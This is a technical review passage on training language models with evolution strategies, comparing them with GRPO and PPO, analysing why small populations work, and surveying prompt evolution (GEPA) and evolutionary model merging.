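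| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 51.6 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 49.9 | 51.3 |

ES scored highest on all seven models, by 2 to 28 points. It used the same settings for every model, whereas PPO and GRPO were tuned separately for each one in a small search over two learning rates and two KL penalty strengths. All the methods evaluated the same number of sampled answers, but Sarkar and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't report the running time or the hardware.

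In the first version, reinforcement learning scored near zero on the smallest Qwen model. This looked like the most dramatic result, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had failed on some models where ES succeeded. The second version, from February 2026, added GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO from VERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning library. Using default settings, without any search for better ones, these scored between 13.0% and 13.5% on the same model, compared with 14.4% for ES. Chance could easily produce a gap of about one point on 2,000 problems. The near-zero scores therefore came from the particular implementations in the first version, and the claim that reinforcement learning fails on this model no longer holds. ES still made the largest gain on every model in the second version.

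Abdi and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they reran the ES code against VERL's GRPO, with 30 answers per question to match the 30 variants. They report each method's peak validation accuracy, in per cent:

| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
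| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within three or four points of GRPO, which is fair for most of the table, but the gap for Llama on Countdown is 22 points. ES scored about the same there as in the original paper (15.2% against 16.8%), while GRPO's score more than doubled. On the Qwen model, both methods did far better than in the original. ES improved partly because Abdi and colleagues put the problems into the chat format that Qwen's developers had used in training. Changes in the reinforcement-learning code and the prompt format changed these scores by more than the difference between the two methods.

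There is much less doubt that ES itself works on Countdown. In *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), a run with only 16 variants, 16 problems per variant and 200 rounds raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.15% to 58.70%. Perturbing only the model's seventh layer raised it to 52.35%, while perturbing two other layers individually gave only 35.25% and 32.00%.

### ARC-AGI and Sudoku

In the second version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues also tested ES on two kinds of puzzle that the models could hardly solve before this training. In ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They replaced the colours with digits and had the model write a Python function that carries out the rule. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 200 tasks, using 50 variants per round for 1,500 rounds. Accuracy on 200 other tasks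 rose from 0.2% to 29.5%.

The Sudoku experiment used 4×4 grids, with 800 puzzles for training and 200 for testing. The score of a model with three billion weights rose from 2.5% to 69.5% in the main results, but the appendix lists the final score as 66.5%. Each round ran 32 variants on all 800 training puzzles, so the 2,500 rounds produced 64 million answers in total.

Some of the Sudoku gain may have little to do with logic. The prompt includes a filled-in grid to show the answer format, and in the published example of a failure, the untrained model copied that grid. Learning not to copy it would by itself improve the score. Also, only 288 different 4×4 grids satisfy the rules, so the 800 training puzzles must share solutions, and most of the test puzzles probably have a solution that also appears in training.

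Qiu and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on either puzzle. For ARC-AGI, they cite an earlier report in which GRPO brought minimal gains, but that report used a different set-up. The puzzle results are evidence that ES can train a model on tasks where the model initially scores close to zero, but they don't show whether another method would do better.

### Mathematics, with one answer and with many

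Reinforcement learning is strongest in mathematics, where developers have spent years refining it. Qiu and colleagues stress that their plain version of ES had no comparable tuning. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the harder problems of the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared the resulting model on five benchmarks with three published models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The ES-trained model beat the starting model on every benchmark, and Qiu and colleagues call its performance competitive with the other three.

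The comparison favours ES in one respect, because Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set and used the benchmark scores to choose which saved versions of the ES model to present. One had a high average across the benchmarks, and another had the highest score on MATH500. Choosing a version by its score on the test questions inflates that score, as also happens when RandOpt picks the best of many variants. The PPO model was also trained on different data.

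Later work found a clearer difference when models get several tries at each problem. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

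Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different scores for larger k. One might solve half the problems every time and the other half never, so its pass@8 is still 50%. Another might solve every problem half the time, which gives a pass@8 of 99.6%. Reinforcement learning tends to push models towards the first pattern, because it keeps raising the probability of answers that have already earned a reward.

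Hayes and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Qiu, trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K. ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two tries and did better with more. With enough tries, the untrained Qwen2.5 models overtook those trained with reinforcement learning, but not those trained with ES. Hayes and colleagues also trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on MATH and compared them with published reinforcement-learning models, and ES again did better with repeated tries. The model card for the smallest of these, Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, lists settings close to the original ones, with 32 variants, 512 problems per round and 500 rounds. According to the card, the reward also went to correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Such answers count towards pass@k too, and with many tries some will be correct by luck.

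Ba and colleagues, a separate group, found the same pattern when both methods used the same amount of computation. GRPO made the larger average gain with one answer per problem, and ES had the higher average with 16 or 32 answers. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on GSM8K did worse than before training at both 16 and 32 answers. Ba and colleagues then split the training equally between the two methods, trying both orders, to combine GRPO's better first answers with the wider coverage of ES.

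## Why thirty variants can steer billions of parameters

Earlier users of ES relied on large populations to average out the noise in each update. Qiu and colleagues say these populations had 10,000 or more variants, for networks with at most a few million weights, but Sarkar and colleagues say the largest population Salimans and colleagues used was 1,440. A theoretical bound from Vemula and colleagues also suggested that bigger models would need more variants.

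In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) trained a network with 3.3 million weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared the ES gradient estimate with the true gradient from backpropagation. With 10,000 variants, the correlation between the two was only 3.9%. ES still reached 97.0% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, compared with 98.7% for ordinary gradient training. They estimated that matching gradient training would take a correlation of about 20%, which required about 274,000 variants.

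Qiu and colleagues used 30 variants per round for a model with seven billion weights, whereas the ratio of variants to weights in the 10,000-variant runs would have meant about 21 million.

### A parent that improves while all its variants are worse

Dailey and colleagues found that ES can keep improving a model even when none of the variants is better than the parent. So the presence of a few better variants among the 30 may not fully explain why ES works, although that explanation would fit Gan and Isola's finding that improvements are common near a large pretrained model.

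In each round, they scored the parent as well as its variants and recorded the share of variants that beat it. This share was substantial at first. Partway through training it fell to about zero and mostly stayed there, while the parent's score kept rising. They call this the evolution strategies paradox, and they show it in three cases:

- OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights, learning Sudoku
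- Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights, learning Countdown
- a network with only 60,000 weights, learning to recognise MNIST digits from a random starting point with 16 variants per round

The language-model runs they analysed in detail used Qwen 2.5 on both puzzles, with the same N, σ and α as Qiu and colleagues. Every variant answered all 800 training problems in every round. The effect is weaker with fewer problems per round, because scores are noisier and some variants beat the parent by luck.

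The update rule allows this because it compares the variants with each other and never with the parent. Suppose every variant in the earlier two-weight example had scored 10 points lower. All four would be far worse than the parent, but their z-scores, and therefore the update, would not change. We still have to explain why all the variants lose a similar amount and why the parent doesn't lose as much when it moves.

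### Why every variant pays a similar penalty

Dailey and colleagues took saved versions of the Qwen model from different points in training and made 300 variants of each at nine values of σ. For the untrained model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but hardly changed the average. After 100 rounds of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average. After 500 rounds on Sudoku, variants at the training value of σ scored several standard deviations below their parent.

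Almost any random change to a partly trained model's weights lowers its score, just as a step in almost any direction from near the top of a ridge loses height. The cause is curvature, the rate at which a slope changes. The drop in score grows with the square of the size of the change, so doubling σ, which sets that size, makes the average drop about four times as large.

The variants lose similar amounts because they are almost equally far from the parent. The length of a random perturbation is close to σ√d, where d is the number of weights. For seven billion weights and σ = 0.001, that is about 84, with a standard deviation of less than 0.001. If the score curved equally in all directions, every variant would lose almost the same amount, and subtracting the average score would remove that loss. Real curvature differs between directions, so some of the loss remains as noise in the ranking.

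Dailey and colleagues checked whether the ranking was still useful by comparing the scores of the same 300 directions at different values of σ. Directions that scored relatively well as small perturbations also tended to do so as large ones, even where all the large ones scored below the parent. The correlation weakened as the difference in σ grew, but stayed positive in most cases.

### Signal and noise in one update

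Dailey and colleagues then worked out how much of an update is useful. Let g be the gradient of the score at the parent, ‖g‖ its length, and ĝ an arrow of length 1 in the same direction. Each perturbation has a part along ĝ and a part at right angles to it:

ε_n = u_n ĝ + v_n.

Here u_n is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and v_n is the random movement in the other d − 1 directions.

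Suppose the score changes linearly near the parent and has no measurement error. Variant n then scores σ‖g‖u_n more than the parent. If the 30 variants' scores have roughly the expected mean and standard deviation, variant n's z-score is Z_n = u_n. The update, (α/N) Σ Z_n ε_n, has two parts.

The signal is the movement along ĝ, which is (α/N) Σ u_n². The average value of u_n² is 1, so the expected signal is

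α.

The noise is the sideways movement, (α/N) Σ u_n v_n. Each term u_n v_n has an average squared length of d − 1. The terms point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to N(d − 1) on average. Taking the square root and multiplying by α/N gives a typical length of

α √((d − 1)/N).

With a single perturbation weighted by its own z-score, the expected signal would also be α, but the noise would be α√(d − 1). Averaging N such weighted perturbations leaves the expected signal unchanged and divides the noise by √N.

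For seven billion weights and 30 variants, √((d − 1)/N) is about 15,000. With α = 0.0005, each round moves the parent 0.0005 in the useful direction and about 7.6 sideways. By the same formula, the sideways movement was about 61 times the useful movement for the small digit classifier, and at least 18 times in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Why the noise does so little harm

Sideways movement lowers the score only when the slope is curved, and the loss grows with the square of the distance. The variants are about 84 away from the parent, but the update moves the parent only about 7.6, or one-eleventh as far, so the parent loses about 1/120 as much to curvature. If the average variant loses 12 points this way, the updated parent loses about 0.1 points. The parent improves as long as the gain from the signal is larger than that loss.

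In the model that Dailey and colleagues use for a curved landscape, the expected gain from one update is approximately

αρ‖g‖ − (α²/2N) tr[Q].

The first term is the gain from the signal, where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variant's score and its movement along the gradient. The second term is the loss from the noise, where tr[Q] is the downward curvature summed over all directions. The number of weights does not appear separately. A billion extra weights that hardly affect the score would lengthen the noise vector but add almost nothing to tr[Q]. The required population size therefore depends on the total curvature, which may be modest even in a huge model.

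The formula also implies that larger populations eventually stop helping, because N affects only how much the noise reduces the improvement. To test this, Dailey and colleagues computed 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes, starting from saved versions of the Sudoku model. The average improvement rose with N until N was about 30, then levelled off, while the updates kept getting shorter.

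### The best size of perturbation

With smaller perturbations (σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025), some Sudoku variants beat their parent, but training made much less progress than with σ = 0.001.

Scores are noisy even with greedy decoding, which always gives the same set of weights the same score. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model along a random direction in small steps, its accuracy jumped up and down over distances much shorter than a typical perturbation, because tiny changes flip individual answers for reasons unrelated to the overall slope. When the perturbation size σ is small, these jumps hide the real differences between variants, and when σ is large, differences in curvature between directions hide them.

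In the same model of a curved landscape, the signal is

α‖g‖ / √( ‖g‖² + σ_ξ²/σ² + (σ²/2) tr[Q²] ),

where σ_ξ is the size of the measurement noise and tr[Q²] is the sum of the squared curvatures. The signal is largest when

σ = ( 2σ_ξ² / tr[Q²] )^(1/4).

The fourth root makes the best σ fairly insensitive to the conditions, so quadrupling the measurement noise only doubles the best σ. When Dailey and colleagues varied σ over 300 rounds of Sudoku training, the smallest and largest values gave worse results, as the formula implies.

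At the best σ, the average variant can score far below the parent. If the gradient explains little of the variation in scores, the gap in standard deviations is about half the square root of the number of curved directions. With a hundred equally curved directions, the average variant would be about five standard deviations below the parent. The best of 30 variants is typically only about two standard deviations above the average, so about 17 curved directions would be enough for the whole population to fall below the parent in a typical round. The paradox can therefore occur even when the settings are well chosen.

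### Following only the best of thirty

Even bad variants may point in useful directions, so Dailey and colleagues tested whether ES would work as well by following only the best one. In each of 500 rounds of Sudoku training, they picked the best of 30 variants at σ = 0.001, shrank its perturbation to the length of a normal ES update, and added it to the parent. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

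According to the signal calculation, following only the best of 30 variants should give a little over a third of the useful movement of an ES update, with the same amount of noise. The best score is about 2.04 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying that variant's perturbation by α/√30 shrinks it to practically the same length as the ES update and leaves about 0.37 times the signal.

### Selection or gradient estimation

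Because of the shrinking step, ES is selection only in the loose sense that the variants' scores determine the next update. No variant survives, and even the best-of-30 method uses the winner only as a direction to move in. If every variant were worse than the parent, Rechenberg's method, which replaces the parent only with a better variant, would stop. Replacing the parent with the best variant regardless would make the model worse.

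ES is better described as a very noisy form of gradient estimation. Zhang and colleagues imitated it by adding random noise to the true gradient. When they matched the noise to the correlation they had measured, the two learning curves were almost identical, including many of their small fluctuations. The calculation by Dailey and colleagues likewise combines an expected movement along the gradient with a great deal of random movement around it. Their equations support the conclusion that gradient estimation still works with far more noise than researchers had thought tolerable, which is more modest than the paradigm shift in optimisation they claim.

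ES estimates the gradient of the average score around the parent, which can differ from the gradient of the parent's own score. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, demonstrated this on a doughnut-shaped landscape, where scores were high around a central hole and zero inside it. With large perturbations, ES settled in the middle of the hole, where the parent scored zero but its variants landed on the high-scoring area around it. With very small perturbations, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary gradient method did. Sarkar and colleagues prove that ES follows the ordinary gradient in very large models if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, so that the variants get ever closer to the parent. The distance of 84 in the language-model experiments is not obviously small in this sense.

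The doughnut is the reverse of the paradox, since the variants score higher than the parent but the parent doesn't move. Both cases make sense if ES raises the average score of the neighbourhood. In the curved landscape that Dailey and colleagues use, that average is a constant amount below the parent's score, so raising the average also raises the parent's score.

Lehman and colleagues also found that ES favours models that tolerate perturbation. They trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, then added random noise to the weights. The networks trained with ES kept significantly more of their performance than those trained with a genetic algorithm or a policy-gradient method. This tolerance has limits, because the language models trained with ES still lost accuracy under the same perturbations that ES had used in training.

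### Rival explanations

Gan and Isola's explanation, that good variants are common near the parent, may explain progress in the early rounds, when many variants beat the parent, but it cannot explain later progress, when none do. ES can still improve then because it needs only a useful ranking of the variants, whereas RandOpt needs some that beat the parent.

Gu and colleagues doubt direct ES because random perturbations are almost at right angles to any useful direction, and the signal calculation confirms that they are. Even in the best case, an ES update to seven billion weights is about 89.996 degrees from the gradient. The update can still be useful, because movement at right angles to the gradient does little harm when most directions are nearly flat.

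Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, explain why most directions might be flat. They propose that a small number of strongly curved directions control most of the improvement on a task, and that this number does not grow in proportion to the model's size. If so, two random perturbations can be almost completely different and still share the few components that affect the task.

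They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and three sets of questions, covering school maths, science and common sense. For each combination of model, task and σ, they scored pools of 240 variants on 320 questions and calculated the expected gain from picking the best of N. In many of these conditions, most variants were no better than the parent, but with a small enough σ the best of 30 still improved on it for every task and model size. The gain levelled off at 30 to 40 variants, and larger models did not need more variants.

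This is weaker evidence than it looks. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the best score among N variants shows diminishing returns as N grows for almost any distribution of scores. They also measured each winner's gain on the same 320 questions used to pick it, so part of the gain is luck. The paradox also shows that ES can progress even when no variant is an improvement, so the best score is not the quantity that matters most.

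Their direct measurements of curvature are more relevant. Using maths scores on 100 questions, they estimated how curvature was spread across directions and found it concentrated in fewer of them in larger models. This fits the formula for the gain from one update, in which the total curvature determines how many variants ES needs. The two accounts are compatible if a model has at least dozens of curved directions, enough for every variant to score below its parent, but far fewer curved directions than weights.

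Liang and colleagues also show that the noise can eventually do harm. With fixed settings, the training score often rose quickly, peaked and then fell, under both ES and GRPO. On Countdown, this happened with 10, 20 and 30 variants, but larger populations delayed and reduced the fall. In their explanation, training soon exhausts the gains in the strongly curved directions, while random movement keeps building up in the weakly curved ones. They suggest stopping early or reducing the noise as training goes on, for example by lowering σ. With z-scored updates, though, step length depends on α and N, not σ, so lowering α or raising N would be the more direct remedy.

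Flat directions may be less common when a model learns from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining a language model with ES required large populations. But small populations can sometimes work without pretraining. The 60,000-weight digit classifier started from random weights and improved with only 16 variants per round.

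## Evolving prompts and recipes for combining models

Almost all of an ES update to a large model moves the weights in directions that don't improve it, because the search varies billions of weights at once. A search can instead vary something short, such as a page of instructions or a few numbers that set how to blend existing models. This leaves far less room for useless variation, but the search can find only behaviour that some prompt or blend produces.

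### Prompts that a language model rewrites

Random changes to text mostly produce nonsense, so EvoPrompt (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the variants. The model combined and reworded prompts from a population, and the best-scoring prompts survived. It was given the prompts but not the mistakes they led to, so its changes were fluent but still guesses. Promptbreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) evolved the instructions for rewording as well as the prompts themselves.

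Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the rewriting model a record of what went wrong. GEPA counts its costs in rollouts, where one rollout is a complete run on one example, including the scoring. It works as follows:

1. Split the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set, and score the starting prompt on every comparison example.
2. Choose a parent from the pool of prompts, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
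3. Run the parent on three examples from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that the model failed to find.
4. Show a language model the prompt and these records, and ask it for an improved prompt.
5. Run this child on the same three examples, and discard it unless it beats its parent.
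6. Score a successful child on the whole comparison set and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the rollouts run out, then return the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

When a system uses several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results, GEPA rewrites them one at a time, in rotation.

The evolved prompts give practical advice about the task. HotpotQA, one of the tasks, has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. The evolved prompt instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

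### Choosing parents from a Pareto front

The obvious choice of parent in step 2 is the prompt with the highest average score. GEPA chooses from a Pareto front instead: the prompts that are best, or tied for best, on at least one comparison example. It first removes any prompt that another prompt dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose the pool contains three prompts:

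| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A search that kept the two prompts with the best averages would discard C, even though C is the only prompt that solves example 3, perhaps because it contains a line about converting units. GEPA keeps C and stops using B as a parent, because A dominates B even though B ties for best on example 1. GEPA then picks the next parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each remaining prompt scores best, so A has a two-thirds chance and C has one-third. A child of C may solve the other two examples while keeping the line about units.

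Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Always choosing the prompt with the best average raised the score by 6.1 points, keeping the best four raised it by 5.1, and choosing from the Pareto front raised it by 12.4. In the run they illustrate, the first method produced one good child, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it.

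Because the model samples its answers at random, a poor prompt can get onto the Pareto front through a lucky answer to one hard example. This wastes some rollouts but rarely affects the final choice, which depends on the average score.

### Six tasks against GRPO

The current version of the paper compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task. Scores are in per cent:

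| Task | Unchanged | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact formatting instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
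| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA averages 6 points higher than GRPO, with about a sixth as many rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues also report "up to 35x fewer rollouts", a figure from IFBench. GEPA had found its best prompt there after 678 rollouts, although the search continued to 3,593. IFBench also has the smallest gain, 1.7 points, or about five of the 294 test questions.

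The comparison may understate what GRPO can do, because it trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, and the researchers tried several settings by hand. But they found a similar gap when they repeated the comparison on a simplified version of HoVer with all the weights trainable. GRPO won only on AIME, where its lead amounts to nine answers out of 150 (30 problems with five attempts at each). In *p1* (2026), GEPA's score stayed close to the unchanged model's on AIME and on HMMT, another maths competition, which supports the idea that competition maths is hard for GEPA.

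*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek improved mainly by finishing its answers and formatting them properly, while Qwen solved more problems. GEPA helped neither model on HotpotQA. It returned the starting prompt for Qwen, and for DeepSeek it chose a prompt that gained 1.3 points on the set used to compare prompts but lost 0.8 on new questions. The 1.3-point gain was probably luck, because when the researchers simulated nine prompts that were no better than the original, the best of the nine typically appeared to gain 2.6 points.

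The two HotpotQA results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks differed. In the newer test, Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that already contained the answer. In the original experiment, the system had to find the articles itself, and the evolved prompts guided its searches. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore have come from better search queries, which the newer test did not require.

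It is unclear how well evolved prompts carry over to other models. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found less transfer. Handwritten prompts beat the evolved ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks and for GLM 5 on one. All of the paper's reported scores are multiples of 1/36, so its tests were probably small.

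### Better search or a better rewriting model

About half of GEPA's gain in the comparison of parent-choosing methods came from the Pareto front, which suggests that search design matters a great deal. Tanveer (2026) goes further in *LEVI*, arguing that a better search can replace a larger rewriting model. LEVI starts from several deliberately different candidates instead of one, groups candidates by how they behave, and keeps the best in each group. To save rollouts, it scores most prompts on only 30 or 40 examples, chosen because they rank prompts in nearly the same order as the full set.

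On four of GEPA's tasks, with Qwen3 8B both answering the questions and rewriting the prompts, LEVI averaged 62.0% and GEPA 61.3%. LEVI used 2,191 rollouts on average and GEPA 4,985. LEVI's lead in accuracy comes almost entirely from IFBench, where it scored 7.7 points higher, and it did worse than GEPA on HoVer and PUPA, so its clearer advantage is that it used fewer rollouts. The methods in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) also used fewer full validations than GEPA (20 compared with 30), and they led on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

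Tanveer tested how much model size matters when evolving computer programs instead of prompts. LEVI normally sends about 90% of its rewriting to a small model and uses a larger one for occasional new ideas. On a transaction-scheduling problem, the small model alone scored slightly higher than the mixture, 67.4 to 64.7. On a problem about spreading work across processors, the small model stopped improving at 57.2, while the mixture reached 63.9. The larger model helped when the search needed a different kind of solution, but wasted money when it only needed refinements.

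Chang and Chen (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Naive Prompt Optimization*. In their method, a "teacher" model reads the feedback and repeatedly revises a single prompt, without a population or a Pareto front. The method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew as the teacher became stronger.

A diverse pool of prompts may mainly protect against bad rewrites, which would reconcile these findings. In the experiments that favoured elaborate search, Qwen3 8B rewrote its own prompts, and a model of that size probably misdiagnoses many failures. A stronger model makes fewer such mistakes, so it has less need for alternative prompts. Misdiagnosis can make a prompt much worse. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for grade-school maths and lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. A method that proposed several explanations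 for the failures, tested them separately and sometimes restarted at random reached 87.6% from the same prompt.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, used GEPA to help with reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, so they evolved prompts for problems that the model solved at most once in six attempts. They then trained the model to produce the resulting solutions without the prompts. A model with four billion weights averaged 63.0% on six maths benchmarks when its own original version rewrote the prompts, but 58.5% when the far larger Kimi-K2 did. GRPO alone reached about 55%, and a single round of rewriting without a search reached 50.4%. However, these scores measure the trained model rather than the prompts, and a stronger model may write prompts that work well but lead to solutions that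 a small model finds hard to learn.

GEPA can also combine prompts from two lines of descent, taking the best version of each component, but this adds little. According to *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), the average rewrite improved the score about ten times as much as the average combination on Qwen3-8B, and combinations slightly lowered the score on GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Recipes for merging models

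Suppose several developers have fine-tuned the same base model for different purposes. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a list of changes, called a task vector. A simple merge adds these changes back to the base in chosen proportions:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_k (θ_k − θ_base),

where θ_k is the k-th fine-tuned model and λ_k is its mixing weight. Before 2024, people mostly chose the mixing weights by intuition. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, replaced intuition with a search. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their work in January 2025, and Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) notes that widely used merging software has since adopted the method.

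The goal was a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. The merge combined one Japanese model and two English maths models, each with seven billion weights and all descended from Mistral 7B. The search covered six numbers, a mixing weight and a density for each model. The density is the share of a model's changes from Mistral 7B that enter the merge. Where the models disagreed about whether a weight should rise or fall, the merge used only the changes on the winning side.

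Akiba and colleagues searched with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws candidate recipes from a probability distribution and adjusts the distribution's centre and shape as it learns. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024), which also uses CMA-ES to choose mixing weights, describes the steps. In each round, the algorithm draws candidates around the centre, ranks them by score, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better ones. It then stretches the distribution in directions that have recently worked. The whole distribution widens when the centre keeps moving the same way and narrows when the centre moves back and forth.

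If more of model A helps only when there is less of model B, the cloud of candidates becomes long and thin after some rounds, and most new candidates trade one model against the other. The ES runs on language models kept the cloud round and the same size. Learning its shape would be impractical there because the algorithm has to store a number for every pair of variables, which means 36 numbers for six variables and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for seven billion weights.

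The search tried 1,000 recipes on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese, which comes to about a million answers. With six variables, the default population size is nine. The final test used 250 other problems, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The last column gives the average on nine general tests of Japanese, and all scores are in per cent:

| Model | Japanese maths | General Japanese |
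|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (English maths) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (English maths) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned ingredient | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Mixing weights, then layer order | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The evolved merge solved far more problems than any of its source models, and more than a merge of the same type with standard settings. It also outperformed models fine-tuned on the same 1,069 problems. However, this doesn't directly compare selection with gradients, because each fine-tuned model started from one source model, while the merge drew on all three. Gradient-based training, including 100 billion tokens of further training in Japanese, had also produced the source models.

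The new model's mathematical ability came from the models merged to make it. WizardMath solves 83.2% of similar problems in English, but it scores badly in Japanese, partly because the test rejects answers that aren't in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues examined problems that a larger merged model had solved and the maths model used to make it had not. They found that the maths model had mainly either reasoned correctly but in English, or made mistakes while working in Japanese, sometimes by misreading the question.

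### Changing the order of the layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Akiba and colleagues also searched for new stacks that switch between the layers of two models. The models had 64 layers in total. The researchers repeated the full list of layers three times and let the search turn each of the 192 slots on or off, which allows 2¹⁹² combinations. A layer may work poorly on input from a layer it wasn't trained to follow, so the search also set how much to amplify or weaken the signal at each jump. Without this scaling, performance fell by more than 20%.

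Rearranging layers alone helped much less than mixing weights. Rearranging the layers of the best mixture raised the maths score from 52.0% to 55.2%, or eight more problems out of 250, but it lowered the general Japanese score and made the model larger. With models of 13 billion weights, the search skipped one layer near the start of the maths model. Removing that layer from the original maths model, without any merging, raised its score from 8% to 10%.

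### Cheaper scoring and wider recipes

Later work reduced the computation the search needs or expanded what it can vary. *MERGE^3* (2025) cuts the computation for scoring about fiftyfold by testing each candidate on a small set of questions and estimating its full score with statistical methods used for school examinations. This lets the search run on a single consumer graphics card. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that this method combined Italian, English, German and Dutch models into one that beat individually fine-tuned models by up to 19% on a science test.

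In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) use the search to choose where to divide the weights between models. Their models compete for limited resources, which keeps the population varied, and the algorithm pairs models that look likely to complement each other. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a generator to propose promising mixing weights, then uses the best merged models as inputs to the next round.

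CMA-ES may not be the best choice for simple recipes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict good candidates, found comparable mixing weights with far fewer evaluations. Bayesian optimisation works less well for layer order, which involves many choices that are mostly on-or-off.

### What each search can reach

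A prompt can add facts that the model lacks. GEPA prompts its rewriting model to include specialised information from the feedback. In one test, GPT-4o had to write programs for a new type of AMD chip, and the feedback included relevant passages from technical manuals. Average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4% to 31%. But the model must already be able to use such facts. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) also proves that a prompt of any length can give a transformer only a limited amount of new information.

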